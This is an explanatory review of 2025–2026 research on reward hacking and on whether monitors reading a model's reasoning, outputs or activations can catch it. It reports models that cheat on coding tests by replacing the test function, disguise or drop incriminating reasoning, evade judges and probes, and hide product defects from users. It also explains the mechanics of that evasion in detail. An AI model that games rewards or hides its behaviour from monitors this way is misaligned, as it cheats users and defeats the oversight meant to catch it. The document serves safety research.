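This method needs no labels showing which outputs are hacks. For comparison, Anwar and colleagues also trained models with such labels, adding 1 to the reward if the monitor's verdict was correct and subtracting 1 if it was wrong.

The information reward cut hacking sharply, even though the penalty for suspicious reasoning was still in place. In coding, hacking fell from 72% to 12%, and the share of programs that passed all three tests rose from 25% to 71%. In maths, hacking almost disappeared. Results in Lean improved less, with hacking at 26% and the monitor right only about half the time.

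With the information reward, the coding monitor was right 88.9% of the time, but only 11.9% of outputs were hacks, so a monitor that never flagged anything would have been right 88.1% of the time. Because the model had mostly stopped hacking, the monitor's high accuracy doesn't show that it could catch the hacks that remained.

The remedy also has drawbacks. In maths, the model got 19% of questions right, compared with 24% for a model trained on the stricter check. The researchers had to tune the reward's strength for each model. Setting it too high made a smaller coding model produce degenerate output that scored well on the information estimate.

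Deleting the passages that copied the answer into the reasoning changed the monitor's accuracy by less than two points in every task, so this obvious way to cheat does not explain the improvement. In Lean, 53% of the reasoning texts did contain the complete final answer, which never happened in the model trained on the stricter check. The Lean model seems to have used its reasoning to draft a translation, and sometimes corrected the draft before answering.

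### Attempts to break the remedy

A more capable model might find better ways to cheat, particularly if it knew about the reward. So Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, with the information reward for 500 steps on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. One version of the prompt told the model that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. Another described the estimate and how a model might exploit it.

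A language-model judge found explicit attempts to game the reward in about 1% of outputs with either disclosure, compared with 0.1% under the standard prompt. The share of reasoning texts with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55% with the first disclosure and to 26% with the second. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the gaming made no meaningful difference to the information estimate, although the estimate was about a quarter higher with the first disclosure than under the standard prompt. Copying often earns little because the estimate compares each piece of reasoning with others for the same question. If they all lead to the same answer, repeating it doesn't make any of them more informative than the rest.

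A private code is a more serious threat because the estimate uses the policy's own probabilities, so text that only the policy can interpret still counts as informative. To test this, the researchers gave small models the artificial task of solving a simple equation correctly while making the monitor predict a wrong answer. Without the information reward, a 3-billion-parameter model left steps out of its reasoning. The monitor rejected nearly all of this reasoning, but the model's accuracy dropped from almost 100% to about 60%.

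With the information reward added, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor in one of five runs and partly achieved both goals in three. In the fifth, which used a monitor that tolerated missing steps, the model produced reasoning the monitor could not interpret. That run had the highest information estimate, but the model could no longer do the task well. The information reward can therefore fail, and a more capable model might not lose as much performance as this small one did when that happens. Anwar and colleagues suggest measuring information with another model's probabilities, but have not tried it.

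### Repairing a model that already evades

In the follow-up, Anwar and colleagues use the information reward in a separate stage of training, with no task reward, labels or monitor. They concentrate on the least informative three-quarters of the reasoning. They also limit how far the model can change its output after a given piece of reasoning, which makes it harder for the model to give old words new private meanings.

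The researchers started with a coding model that had learned to evade its monitor. It hacked 86% of the time, and the monitor caught 1.4% of those hacks. After the extra training, the model hacked 27% of the time, and the monitor caught 37% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 4% of outputs without hacks. The monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks, but undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all outputs to about 17%.

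Without the limit on changes, the monitor caught 55% of hacks and the model hacked only 11% of the time. But false alarms rose to 20%, and just 21% of programs passed all the tests, compared with 49% under the limit. Most programs failed even the visible tests.

Most of the improvement came from the model reasoning and acting differently, rather than admitting to the same hacks. When the researchers swapped reasoning between the original and repaired models, they found that the original model already tended to write correct code after reasoning like the repaired model's. The repair mainly made that kind of reasoning more common.

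The training can have side effects that are hard to predict. In an earlier version of the work, the researchers applied a similar objective to Qwen3-32B and measured how often the model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. The rate rose from 12% to 28% when they strongly restricted changes in the output, but fell to 7% with a weak restriction. The model also complied with far fewer harmful requests, although nothing in the reward favoured refusing. In these repair experiments, every model that lost its monitorability did so because the researchers deliberately degraded it. It is not known whether a repaired model would stay readable if developers trained it against a monitor again.

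### Telling the model about the monitor

The models in the main experiments did not need to be told that a monitor existed. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels tested what difference this information makes. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B on synthetic documents describing a monitor that reads its chain of thought, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming problems. The model could cheat by rewriting the tests, but its reward fell by 0.5 if the monitor detected reasoning about doing so. Across five runs, models trained on the documents learned to hack undetected roughly 40% faster than control models, although both groups started at similar rates.

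People gave the model information about the monitor here, so its evasion was less of an independent discovery than in the Lean experiment. But the documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and the control models also learned to evade the monitor, though later. Haskins and colleagues point out that their documents gave the model far more concentrated exposure to the subject than ordinary training data would, and that their monitor was simpler than the best available. They also can't tell whether the model used what it had read to reason about the monitor or had just learned to avoid certain topics. Either could speed up the search for a way past the monitor, but only the first would involve anything like a plan.

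Before any reinforcement learning, documents of this kind made the model in a customer-service task hide product defects while showing less sign of it in its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues reproduced that model and applied their repair. The share of responses that denied a known defect fell from 56% to 25%. The monitor caught 93% of the remaining denials, up from 40%, a much better detection rate than they achieved with the coding model.

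### Probes that still detected the hacks

A model that leaves a hack out of its reasoning may still represent it internally. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* tests this idea on open models trained with both a task reward and a monitor reward. One environment used the MBPP coding problems, which a model can solve honestly. In the other, Largest Island, hacking was the only way to earn the reward. In both, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept hacking.

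The researchers then applied linear probes to the models' activations at points in the reasoning text. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of activation values and flags the output if the sum is high enough. The probes still caught a high share of hacks after the text monitor had stopped working, so the activations contained information that the monitor could not get from the words. The probes' practical usefulness also depends on their false positive rate, because a probe can catch more hacks simply by flagging more outputs.

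The training penalised the models for what the text monitor flagged, but the probes did not affect the reward, so nothing pushed the models to change the activations the probes relied on. This made the test much easier for the probes than the one the text monitor had failed. In other experiments, policies have learned to evade probes that did affect their reward.

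## Reasoning that stopped being informative without being penalised

Keeping the monitor's verdict on the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative, although the experiments above suggest it would be. In Anwar and colleagues' unpenalised runs, the monitor did badly in maths and Lean even though its verdicts had no effect on training. Two other sets of experiments test the idea more directly. One never penalised the model for revealing anything, and the other included runs that penalised only a summary the model wrote after its reasoning.

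### Flawed rewards with no monitor in training

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained two copies of the same model on the same prompts. The control copy got a reward that matched the instructions, while the other got a flawed reward that favoured something else. They did this with three open models (OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano) on three tasks, using three random seeds for each.

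In the length task, the prompt gave a word limit, which the researchers set so that about nine in ten of the model's ordinary answers would fit. The flawed reward was given only for answers over the limit. In the judging task, the model divided a score of 1 between two responses that human raters had liked equally, one labelled as Gemini's and the other as Claude's. The true reward was highest for an even split, and the flawed reward was highest for giving Gemini 0.9. In the coding task, each problem came with ten tests. The true reward required a program to pass all ten. The flawed reward required it to pass at least one and fail at least one, so a correct program did not receive it.

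The monitor was another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. It received the instructions, the question and the reasoning, but not the output, and classified the policy as pursuing either the stated goal or a different one. The reward did not depend on these classifications or on anything about the reasoning, apart from a penalty for running out of space.

Models trained on the flawed rewards hacked 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the controls. The rate was at least 93% for every model in the length and judging tasks, and between 59% and 67% in coding. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks.

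Yan and Hewitt measure monitorability with g-mean², a score from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI. It multiplies the true positive rate by the true negative rate, which is the share of good outputs that the monitor doesn't flag. A perfect monitor scores 1, and a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. Yan and Hewitt use two versions. The *reward-intent* score measures how well the monitor can tell which of the two rewards a model was trained with. The *intervention* score measures how well it catches hacks, adjusted for hacks that would have happened anyway, since the controls sometimes hack too.

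Suppose the model with the flawed reward hacks 60% of the time and its control hacks 15% of the time. The flawed reward then accounts for (60 − 15)/60, or 75%, of the first model's hacks, and the monitor needs to flag only that share for full marks. If it flags 18% of the hacks, it gets 0.18/0.75 = 0.24. If it also doesn't flag 95% of the control's outputs and 95% of the first model's honest outputs, the intervention score is 0.24 × 0.95, or about 0.23.

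The actual averages were 0.13 for intervention and 0.17 for reward intent. A monitor that flagged outputs by coin toss would score about 0.25, but that score makes it look better than it is, because it would raise a false alarm on half of all honest outputs. The real monitor failed mainly by missing hacks.

"Degrades", in the paper's title, is a little strong. The scores were low throughout training, so in most runs the model's reasoning never revealed the hack to the monitor, even when the hacking began.

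### Why the reasoning follows the prompt and the output follows the reward

The prompt was the same whichever reward was used, and the reward depended on the output. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question, the group size that Yan and Hewitt used. All eight begin with the same reasoning about keeping within 909 words, but two run over. Under the flawed reward, those two answers have an advantage of 0.75 each and the other six have −0.25 each (Yan and Hewitt subtract the group's average but do not divide by the standard deviation). The advantages add up to zero, so training has no net effect on the shared reasoning but favours longer outputs. The model can keep reasoning about its instructions as it did before training, even as its output comes to follow the reward.

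Something like this happened in the length task, where outputs grew to as much as three times the limit while the reasoning was still mainly about staying within it. But the reasoning had also changed in a less obvious way. When Yan and Hewitt had the original, untrained models write answers from the trained models' reasoning, the answers went over the limit between 85% and 93% of the time. The reasoning listed many topics, and a model that tries to cover them all writes a long answer, even if the reasoning never mentions going over the limit.

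In the length task, the text contained information about the hack, but the monitor mostly failed to predict what would follow from it. Anwar and colleagues call this the information gap. A weaker monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, missed even more of the long lists.

In the judging task, the reasoning often ended with the lopsided score itself, which the untrained models copied, yet the monitor caught almost none of these hacks. The reasoning rarely mentioned that the favoured response carried Gemini's name, and a lopsided score presumably doesn't look suspicious to a monitor without the information that people liked both responses equally. The stronger monitor did no better than the weaker one.

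In some coding runs, the reasoning included a draft of the program, which the monitor could check, and it often noticed that the draft was wrong. In others, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which left the monitor nothing to check.

These rewards directly contradicted the instructions, which real flawed rewards seldom do. Weak software tests, for example, usually reward both correct programs and hacks. Yan and Hewitt partly tested whether the contradiction mattered by removing the word limit from the prompt and training on the same flawed reward. The average intervention score changed only from 0.21 to 0.19, so the monitor's failure in the length task did not depend on the contradiction. They did not try a reward that honest work could also earn in full.

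### Penalising only the summary

Another group of researchers, also in 2026, compared penalties on two parts of a model's output. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models, on multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt. The system prompt told the model to ignore the hint, but training rewarded answers that followed it. The hint was either incorrect grading scores, a belief stated by the user, a narrow set of tests that a faulty program would pass, or a benefit to the user from choosing the immoral option.

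A language model acting as overseer subtracted reward if the text revealed that the policy was using the hint. In some runs the overseer penalised the chain of thought, and in others only the summary that the user would see. Each run used three of the four kinds of question, plus 800 ordinary questions, and the researchers held back the fourth kind for testing. They rotated which kind they held back and repeated the training with four random seeds. They also tested the models on medical questions in which the user holds a false and dangerous belief.

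When the penalty applied to the reasoning, the models followed the hints nearly every time in the training tasks, and the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. The same happened on the held-back tasks and the medical questions. It also happened when the penalty applied only to the summary, even though no reward or penalty in those runs depended on whether the reasoning revealed the hint. In one medical example, a model trained this way claimed to be unsure about basic first aid for burns and then agreed with a user who favoured essential oils.

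For these results, the researchers plotted the clearest examples of unwanted generalisation from the four runs, as they state in the captions. These examples establish that obfuscation can carry over to new tasks, but they are poor evidence of how often it does.

The obfuscation also failed to carry over in places. During training, the hints sat inside special tags, so the models might have learned only a rule about the tags. To check, the researchers rewrote the test questions with the hints in ordinary prose. Obfuscation in the 8-billion-parameter model still carried over to the questions about programs and grading scores, though more weakly. It did not carry over to the questions about users' beliefs, and the results for immoral choices diverged. This suggests that some of what the models learned went beyond formatting, but the format probably helped.

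Yan and Hewitt's results are also a warning against assuming that, without the penalty, the models would have reasoned openly about the hints.

### Two routes from outputs to reasoning

Drori and colleagues had earlier found that pressure on outputs can obfuscate reasoning. Schulz (2025) summarises their two proposed explanations in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*.

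*Conditional spillover* happens because the output depends on the reasoning before it. If the reasoning mentions the hint, the summary is more likely to mention it too and lose reward. The update then makes both the reasoning and the summary less likely. Over many updates, reasoning that leaves out the hint becomes more common because the summaries that follow it tend to leave it out too.

*Parametric spillover* happens because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the summary. A model that learns to avoid a subject in its summaries may avoid it in its reasoning too, much as training on one task can change behaviour on another. This would happen even if the reasoning had no influence on the summary.

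The two routes need different remedies. Schulz notes that having one model write the reasoning and another write the answer blocks the parametric route, but the conditional route stays open if the penalty on the summary still updates the model that reasons. Applying that penalty only to the words of the summary should block the conditional route but leave the parametric one open. Either route could explain the Qwen3 results.

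Developers can also put pressure on a model's reasoning without penalising it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that if developers use a monitor to find and fix flawed training tasks, the flaws that remain in later training runs are the ones the monitor missed. If people see the reasoning while they rate outputs, it may also influence their ratings, and a reward model trained on those ratings can pass their preferences about reasoning on to the model being trained.

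### When a task cannot be done without written reasoning

The main counterargument is that a model can leave out of its written reasoning only what it doesn't need to write down. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model's *propensity* to think out loud, which training can easily change, and the *necessity* of doing so. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models, information moves from earlier layers to later ones as the model produces each word. To feed a result from a late layer back into an early one, the model has to write something and read it again. A long enough chain of steps must therefore pass through the text.

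By Schulz's account, Emmons and colleagues similarly distinguish reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer from reasoning that merely rationalises it. They found that 2025 models reported their steps faithfully when they needed the reasoning to reach an answer, but enough reinforcement learning against the monitor eventually defeated it.

Neither of the experiments above tests this reply. Choosing the answer that a hint points to requires no written reasoning, which the Qwen3 researchers list as a limitation. Writing too many words or favouring a name doesn't require any either. Even in coding, some models kept hacking after their reasoning had shrunk to almost nothing. The results therefore apply to misbehaviour simple enough to carry out without written reasoning, and don't show what would happen with a plan that needs many steps.

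However, the length task shows a weakness in the reply. The reasoning helped produce the hack, as the test with untrained models showed, but it still looked innocent. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even when a model must reason in text to complete a task, the incriminating part could be missing or the text could be hard to interpret. They also accept that some harmful acts may need little reasoning.

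The reply also covers fewer tasks than it did in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how hard a maths problem models could solve without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes gains of this kind to base models that predict text better and to some architectural changes, neither of which involves a penalty on reasoning.

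### Training a model to mention its reward

Yan and Hewitt noticed that their models reasoned about whatever was in the prompt. Their remedy, *reward description training*, puts a description of the reward there. The developer doesn't need to know what the flaw is:

1. During a first training run, the developer regularly samples answers to 50 held-out questions and stores them with their rewards.
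2. A language model looks at answers to the five questions whose rewards varied most and writes eight guesses about what the reward favours.
3. The developer adds each guess to the original model's prompt and keeps the one that raises its reward most.
4. Training starts again from the original model, with the chosen description in the prompt for half the answers in each group. The update treats those answers as if the description had not been there, so the model learns to bring the subject up unprompted.

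Only half the answers get the description because nearly all reasoning mentions it when it is present. If every answer in a group had it, both high-scoring and low-scoring answers would mention the reward, so training would not teach the model to mention it.

The guesses were often accurate. For the judging task, one was that the reward favoured Gemini's response "regardless of response quality". After the second training run, a coding model wrote in its reasoning, "We need to produce buggy solution". The monitor now flagged 85% of hacks, up from 18%. The table averages the results over the three models.

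| Task | Hack rate, before → after | Intervention score, before → after | Reward-intent score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100% → 78% | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.68 |
| Judging | 98% → 100% | 0.02 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Coding | 62% → 60% | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.82 |
| All | 87% → 79% | 0.13 → 0.37 | 0.17 → 0.59 |

The average gains on a 100-point scale are 24 points for intervention and 42 for reward intent. The gap comes largely from coding, where a program that fails every test doesn't count as a hack. When a model sets out to write a faulty program and makes it so faulty that it fails every test, the monitor loses points on the intervention score even though it read the reasoning correctly.

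Unlike the information reward that Anwar and colleagues used, this method does little to reduce hacking. The overall drop in hacking comes mostly from gpt-oss-120b in the length task, which hacked only 45% of the time after the second run and did not become more monitorable. The method also causes false alarms. In the judging task, the *true* reward was described as favouring an exact tie regardless of the quality of the responses. Control models that repeated this description sounded as if they were cheating, and the monitor flagged them.

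A developer might get much of the benefit by stopping at step 3 and reading the description. If it says that the reward favours Gemini regardless of quality, the developer has good reason to repair the reward before training anything else. But some descriptions would be misleading. For two of the control models in coding, the reward simply checked all ten tests, yet according to the chosen description it favoured familiar-looking solutions and might reject valid alternatives.

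### Evasion or uninformative reasoning?

"Evasion" is the right word when training rewarded a model for getting past a check and its reasoning revealed less as a result, as in the penalised coding runs by Anwar and colleagues. Yan and Hewitt's models had no check to get past, so the word doesn't fit their results. The models' reasoning was uninformative in some coding runs, and in the length task it was informative to a reader who could see what a long list of topics would lead to.

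In the runs with a penalised summary, the models learned to get past the overseer that read their summaries, which is evasion. Whether their reasoning also counts as evasion depends on how it changed. Under conditional spillover, training favoured reasoning that left out the hint because it led to summaries that were penalised less. Under parametric spillover, the reasoning changed as a side effect, and the change brought no reward.

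Outsiders usually can't see what a deployed model's training rewarded. AISI ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, often without reasoning about it in writing. Some wrote almost nothing before the flagged step. AISI does not think they were trying to deceive anyone, as Help Net Security reported in *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). It is safer to call this reasoning "uninformative", which makes no claim about the cause. Even a developer may not know the cause at first. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning, an incident Redwood Research examines in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

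A developer who calls this problem evasion will want to remove the monitor from the reward. That would have changed nothing for Yan and Hewitt, whose monitor was never part of the reward. A program that counted the words in each answer, however, would have caught every hack in the length task.

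## A coding model trained against a judge and a probe

In the last two sections, monitors read the models' written reasoning. Wong and colleagues turned that reasoning off in their model, Qwen3-4B, so a monitor had to work from the model's answer or its internal activations. They tested both kinds of monitor, and the paper draws on 670 training runs.

### The loophole and the monitors

The training set contained 992 programming problems from LeetCode, a website of practice questions for job interviews. The untrained model solved about 20% of them. A program earned 3 points for passing all the tests and another 0.5 for compiling. The prompt gave the name of the function that would run the tests, which created a loophole. If the model's program defined a function with the same name, that function replaced the real tests. An answer counted as a hack if it passed its own tests but failed the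 real ones.

Nobody prompted the model to hack or trained it on examples of hacking, and a correct program earned just as much reward. *Steering RL Training* (2025), the team's first report on the task, found that the untrained model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers, or about once every four steps at 256 answers per step. Those rare attempts were enough for every run on these problems without a monitor to end in hacking.

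The judge was Qwen3 235B, a much larger model from the same family, which scored each answer from 0 to 10 for signs of reward hacking. Its instructions described reward hacking in general terms and did not mention the loophole. The probe was a small network that read activations at layer 22 of the coding model's 36. It had been trained to detect deception, using datasets unrelated to these problems. When a monitor flagged an answer, the reward fell by 3, the value of a correct solution.

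On a test set collected beforehand, the judge caught 67% of hacks and the probe caught 51%. Many hacks would therefore have got past them even if the model hadn't learned to evade them. The paper's abstract overstates the accuracy of such monitors when it calls them "highly accurate".

Wong and colleagues counted a run as hacked if hacks came to outnumber correct answers. With either monitor, most of the ten 400-step runs were hacked. They then closed the loophole and tested the trained models. Those trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer, so most of the benefit of training was lost.

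### Two ways past a probe

Wong and colleagues call it *semantic evasion* when a model exploits errors the probe already made, and *representation evasion* when its activations shift and cause new ones. To separate the two, they ran each answer through both the trained model and the original, and applied the probe to each model's activations. The text is identical, so only a change in the activations can make the scores differ. This difference is the *representation drift*. An answer that scores 0.7 in the original model and 0.4 in the trained one has a drift of −0.3. If an answer already scores low in the original model, the evasion is semantic.

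In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first. Representation evasion followed only after hacking had become the dominant behaviour, and the drift eventually averaged −0.24. A plausible reason is that exploiting an existing blind spot raises the reward immediately, whereas activations shift a little with each update. Also, once nearly every answer in a group is a hack that passes the tests, differences in reward come mainly from the probe. Someone who examined only the finished model would find both kinds of evasion but could not tell which had let the hacking start.

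The penalty reached the model only as a number, and the training algorithm did not calculate how a change in the activations would change the probe's score. Earlier work had found that a penalty of this kind did not produce representation evasion. These runs show that it can, but they do not show how choosing between answers changes the activations.

The drift was mostly local. Wong and colleagues had trained similar probes at four other layers but left them out of the reward. Drift was large at layer 22, smaller at layer 18 and absent at layer 9, and scores at layers 27 and 35 rose slightly. A spare probe at another layer might therefore have kept working, at least while it stayed out of the reward.

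Activations can also drift when the model isn't hacking. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never learned to hack. The probe initially flagged about 60% of answers, all wrongly, and by the end it flagged almost none, so it had become more accurate on the training answers. But it caught 48% of known hacks, down from 89% before training. A developer would have seen a clean run and had no reason to suspect that the probe had become worse at detecting hacks.

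A probe trained on the hack itself did better. Wong and colleagues trained it on answers from three unmonitored runs that had hacked, then used it to penalise new runs, which suppressed hacking. When they reused the same three seeds, so that the model saw the problems in the same order, there was no drift. With seven new seeds, hacking remained suppressed, but the drift was −0.32, at least as large as with the original probe. To build such a probe, a developer has to know the hack and let the model learn it first.

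### What changed in the hacks the judge saw

Wong and colleagues used language models to find out how hacks were getting past the judge. One model compared answers from the monitored runs with a control set and proposed traits that distinguished them. Merging duplicates left 80 traits, of which the researchers discarded eight. Another model then looked for each trait in answers from within 40 steps of the point where hacking broke out. In the table of selected results, a negative correlation means the judge was less accurate on hacks with the trait.

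| Trait | Share of hacks without a monitor | Share of hacks with the judge's penalty | Correlation with judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation after the code | 5% | 29% | −0.03 |
| Printed test results with labels | 5% | 21% | −0.03 |
| Answer starts directly with code | 90% | 64% | −0.13 |
| Comment admitting the code is broken or inefficient | 42% | 6% | 0.17 |
| Closing paragraph that hedges about correctness | 12% | 3% | 0.14 |

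Wong and colleagues emphasise the explanations and printed test results, which make a hack look like careful work. Both became much more common, but a correlation of −0.03 accounts for only about a tenth of one percent of the variation in whether the judge was right. The trait with the strongest negative correlation, starting directly with code, became less common under the penalty, the opposite of what one would expect if the model were learning to use it.

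The traits that disappeared are more convincing evidence. The judge did best on hacks in which the model admitted that the code was broken or inefficient. Under the penalty, the share of hacks with such an admission fell from 42% to 6%, close to the 7% rate in ordinary answers from models trained without the loophole.

The overall pattern is unlikely to be luck. Of 70 tests, 37 were statistically significant, while chance would produce about 3.5. The significance levels are approximate because answers from the same run are not independent. The judge's instructions included a warning not to treat comments and explanations as faithful descriptions of what the code did, but the warning evidently wasn't enough.

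### Judges the model had never trained against

If the model had learned only the quirks of one judge, a different judge should still have caught it. Wong and colleagues took the answers from three of the runs penalised by Qwen3 235B and gave them to three held-out judges with the same instructions.

| Judge | Accuracy before training | Hacks caught before training | Drop in accuracy by the end |
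|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B (used in training) | 86% | 67% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87% | 84% | 34% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92% | 87% | 33% |
| GLM 5.1 | 85% | 67% | 30% |

Part of such a drop can happen without any evasion. As hacking spreads, a judge's accuracy depends more on the share of hacks it catches and less on how well it recognises honest work. If every answer were a hack and GLM 5.1 still caught 67% of them, its accuracy would fall from 85% to 67%. The confidence interval for its drop runs from 12% to 48%, so this effect could explain much of the drop. The same effect could account for at most about 3 points of DeepSeek's drop and about 5 points of Kimi's, so their drops are much better evidence that the evasion transferred.

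Judges tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, $n$ judges with an average correlation $\rho$ are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which here gives 10/2.89, or about 3.5. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were worth only about two.

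Those figures come from judges grading outputs that had not been optimized against them, and a correlation of 0.21 looks too small to explain why the held-out judges lost at least two-thirds as much accuracy as the judge used in training. The shared instructions may have contributed, or the model may have learned to make hacks look innocent in general, which would work on almost any reader. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better instructions might have resisted, but three runs are too few to tell. Still, a developer who keeps a second judge as a check should not assume that it will catch what the first one misses.

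### Why accuracy before training predicted so little

GLM 5.1 had the lowest accuracy of the four judges before training, and it caught no more hacks than Qwen3 235B. But when each judge supplied the penalty in its own set of runs, models trained against GLM went on to solve 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained against Qwen3 235B. GLM scores higher on general measures of capability, and the more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy during training, though this pattern comes from only four judges. Letting a judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM worse. When it reasoned, GLM seems to have been more easily persuaded by comments that justified replacing the tests.

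*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the case for stronger judges, which reduced exploitation but did not end it. In its experiments, a judge marked a policy's answers to medical and science questions against a list of criteria. When the policy began to get credit for a criterion, the researchers had a stronger panel of models check whether its answers really met it. With GPT-OSS-120B as the stronger judge, the panel rejected between 15% and 28% of these new credits, with no upward trend. Gupta and Joshi report that under a weak judge on medical questions, the share of undeserved credit grew from 39% to 65% during training.

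Wong and colleagues made the simulated monitors by flipping 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels at random, so their errors had no pattern to learn. The 90% and 70% accurate ones matched or beat the real monitors both at suppressing hacks and at preserving what the model learned about programming.

The rewards help explain the result at 90%. Nearly every answer earns 0.5 for compiling. A hack gains another 3 but loses 3 if the monitor catches it, so a caught hack ends with 0.5 and a missed one with 3.5. When the monitor catches 90% of hacks, a hack earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average. By the time hacking usually broke out, honest attempts were succeeding about 35% of the time. After losing 0.3 to false alarms, they earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.3 = 1.25 on average.

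More generally, if the monitor's accuracy is $a$ and the model solves a share $s$ of problems, honest work earns more than hacking when

$$s > 2(1-a)$$

At 90% accuracy, the model has to solve more than 20% of problems for honest attempts to earn more reward than hacking, and it started at about that rate. This may be why one of the three runs with such a monitor in *Steering RL Training* still ended in hacking. At 70% accuracy, the model would need to solve 60%, far more than it could, so hacking still earned more reward on average. A monitor this poor could match the real ones mainly because they held up so badly.

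If accuracy is a poor guide to which blind spot the search will find, developers need another, and Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) propose one in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. Language-model judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone punctuation mark or a bare assertion that the answer is correct. For 14 such patterns, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the model produced the pattern and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying these two rates by the 256 answers in a step gives the pattern's *exposure*, the number of times per step that training would reward it. A pattern that makes up 2% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1, while one that makes up 0.5% and is accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2.

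Exploitation occurred in 12 of their 36 main runs. The first pattern to spread had the highest exposure in all 12, but was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six. The judge's overall accuracy was a misleading predictor of exploitation. On hard problems, a judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs, while one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one of three.

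Exposure predicts only how exploitation starts. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later displaced the first one. The policy almost never produced these patterns naturally, so the researchers planted them in its fine-tuning data. Three runs without planting showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The exposure scale also doesn't carry over from one experiment to another. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs, but the loophole that Wong and colleagues studied began with an exposure of at most 0.23, and the unmonitored model found it every time.

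### Weak penalties and strong ones

Wong and colleagues tested whether a larger penalty could compensate for a mediocre monitor by varying how much of the reward came from the monitor. They set the penalty at 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for a correct solution, changed the threshold for flagging, and compared a fixed penalty with a *progressive* one that grew with the monitor's score. To put these settings on one scale, they divided the average size of the penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps, before hacking emerged.

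Weak penalties failed because a hack earned more than an honest attempt even when the monitor caught it. At half weight, a caught hack earns 0.5 + 3 − 1.5 = 2 points, while an honest attempt earns 1.55 on average at a 35% success rate. The model could therefore learn the hack without first learning to evade the monitor, and in these runs it did. As the monitor's share of the reward rose, the model hacked in fewer runs (a correlation of −0.65).

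But in the runs with probes, a larger share also came with more representation drift. That correlation is much weaker, at −0.24, so a stronger penalty does risk teaching evasion, but this risk is far less predictable than the benefit.

The strongest penalties could make the model stop attempting the problems. With a progressive probe penalty at double weight, four in ten runs *degenerated* in this way. In one of them, the probe was penalising most answers, many of them wrongly, so most rewards in a group were negative. The few answers that made no attempt at the problem earned no points for correctness, but the probe didn't flag them, so they scored better than the rest of the group and training made them more common. Around step 250, correct answers and penalties both fell to zero. Other degenerate models wrote blank space or gibberish.

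Wong and colleagues count this as evasion, and the probe results support them. In the runs that collapsed against a probe, drift averaged −0.62, more than twice the usual amount. Collapse was rare, occurring in 12 of the 670 runs. In two of those 12, the researchers gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, which probably caused the collapse.

### Dropping flagged answers instead of penalising them

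A developer can also leave flagged answers out of the update so that they don't affect the model, which is called *screening*. With the probe, screening prevented representation drift completely, presumably because flagged answers were no longer penalized. It did not prevent semantic evasion, because hacks that the probe already missed stayed in the batch with full reward and training kept reinforcing them. With the judge, screening worked no better than a penalty.

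More surprisingly, hacking still broke out in four of ten runs when Wong and colleagues screened perfectly, using the true labels to remove every hack. This happened because a program that replaced the tests but also solved the problem did not count as a hack, so it stayed in the batch and earned the full reward. Failed attempts to replace the tests stayed in as well. The model learned to replace the tests routinely, and nothing taught it that a hack was worse than an honest failure.

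*Steering RL Training*, which used three seeds and half as many steps, had found little hacking in the same comparison. With perfect labels, models trained with a penalty hacked about 0% of the time and models trained with screening 0.9%. Screening could still fail when the monitor was imperfect. In one run the probe removed more than half of the answers, so the few hacks it missed dominated the rest of the batch. At equal monitor accuracy, however, screening left the model about two points better at programming than a penalty did, because false alarms did less harm.

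### Easier problems

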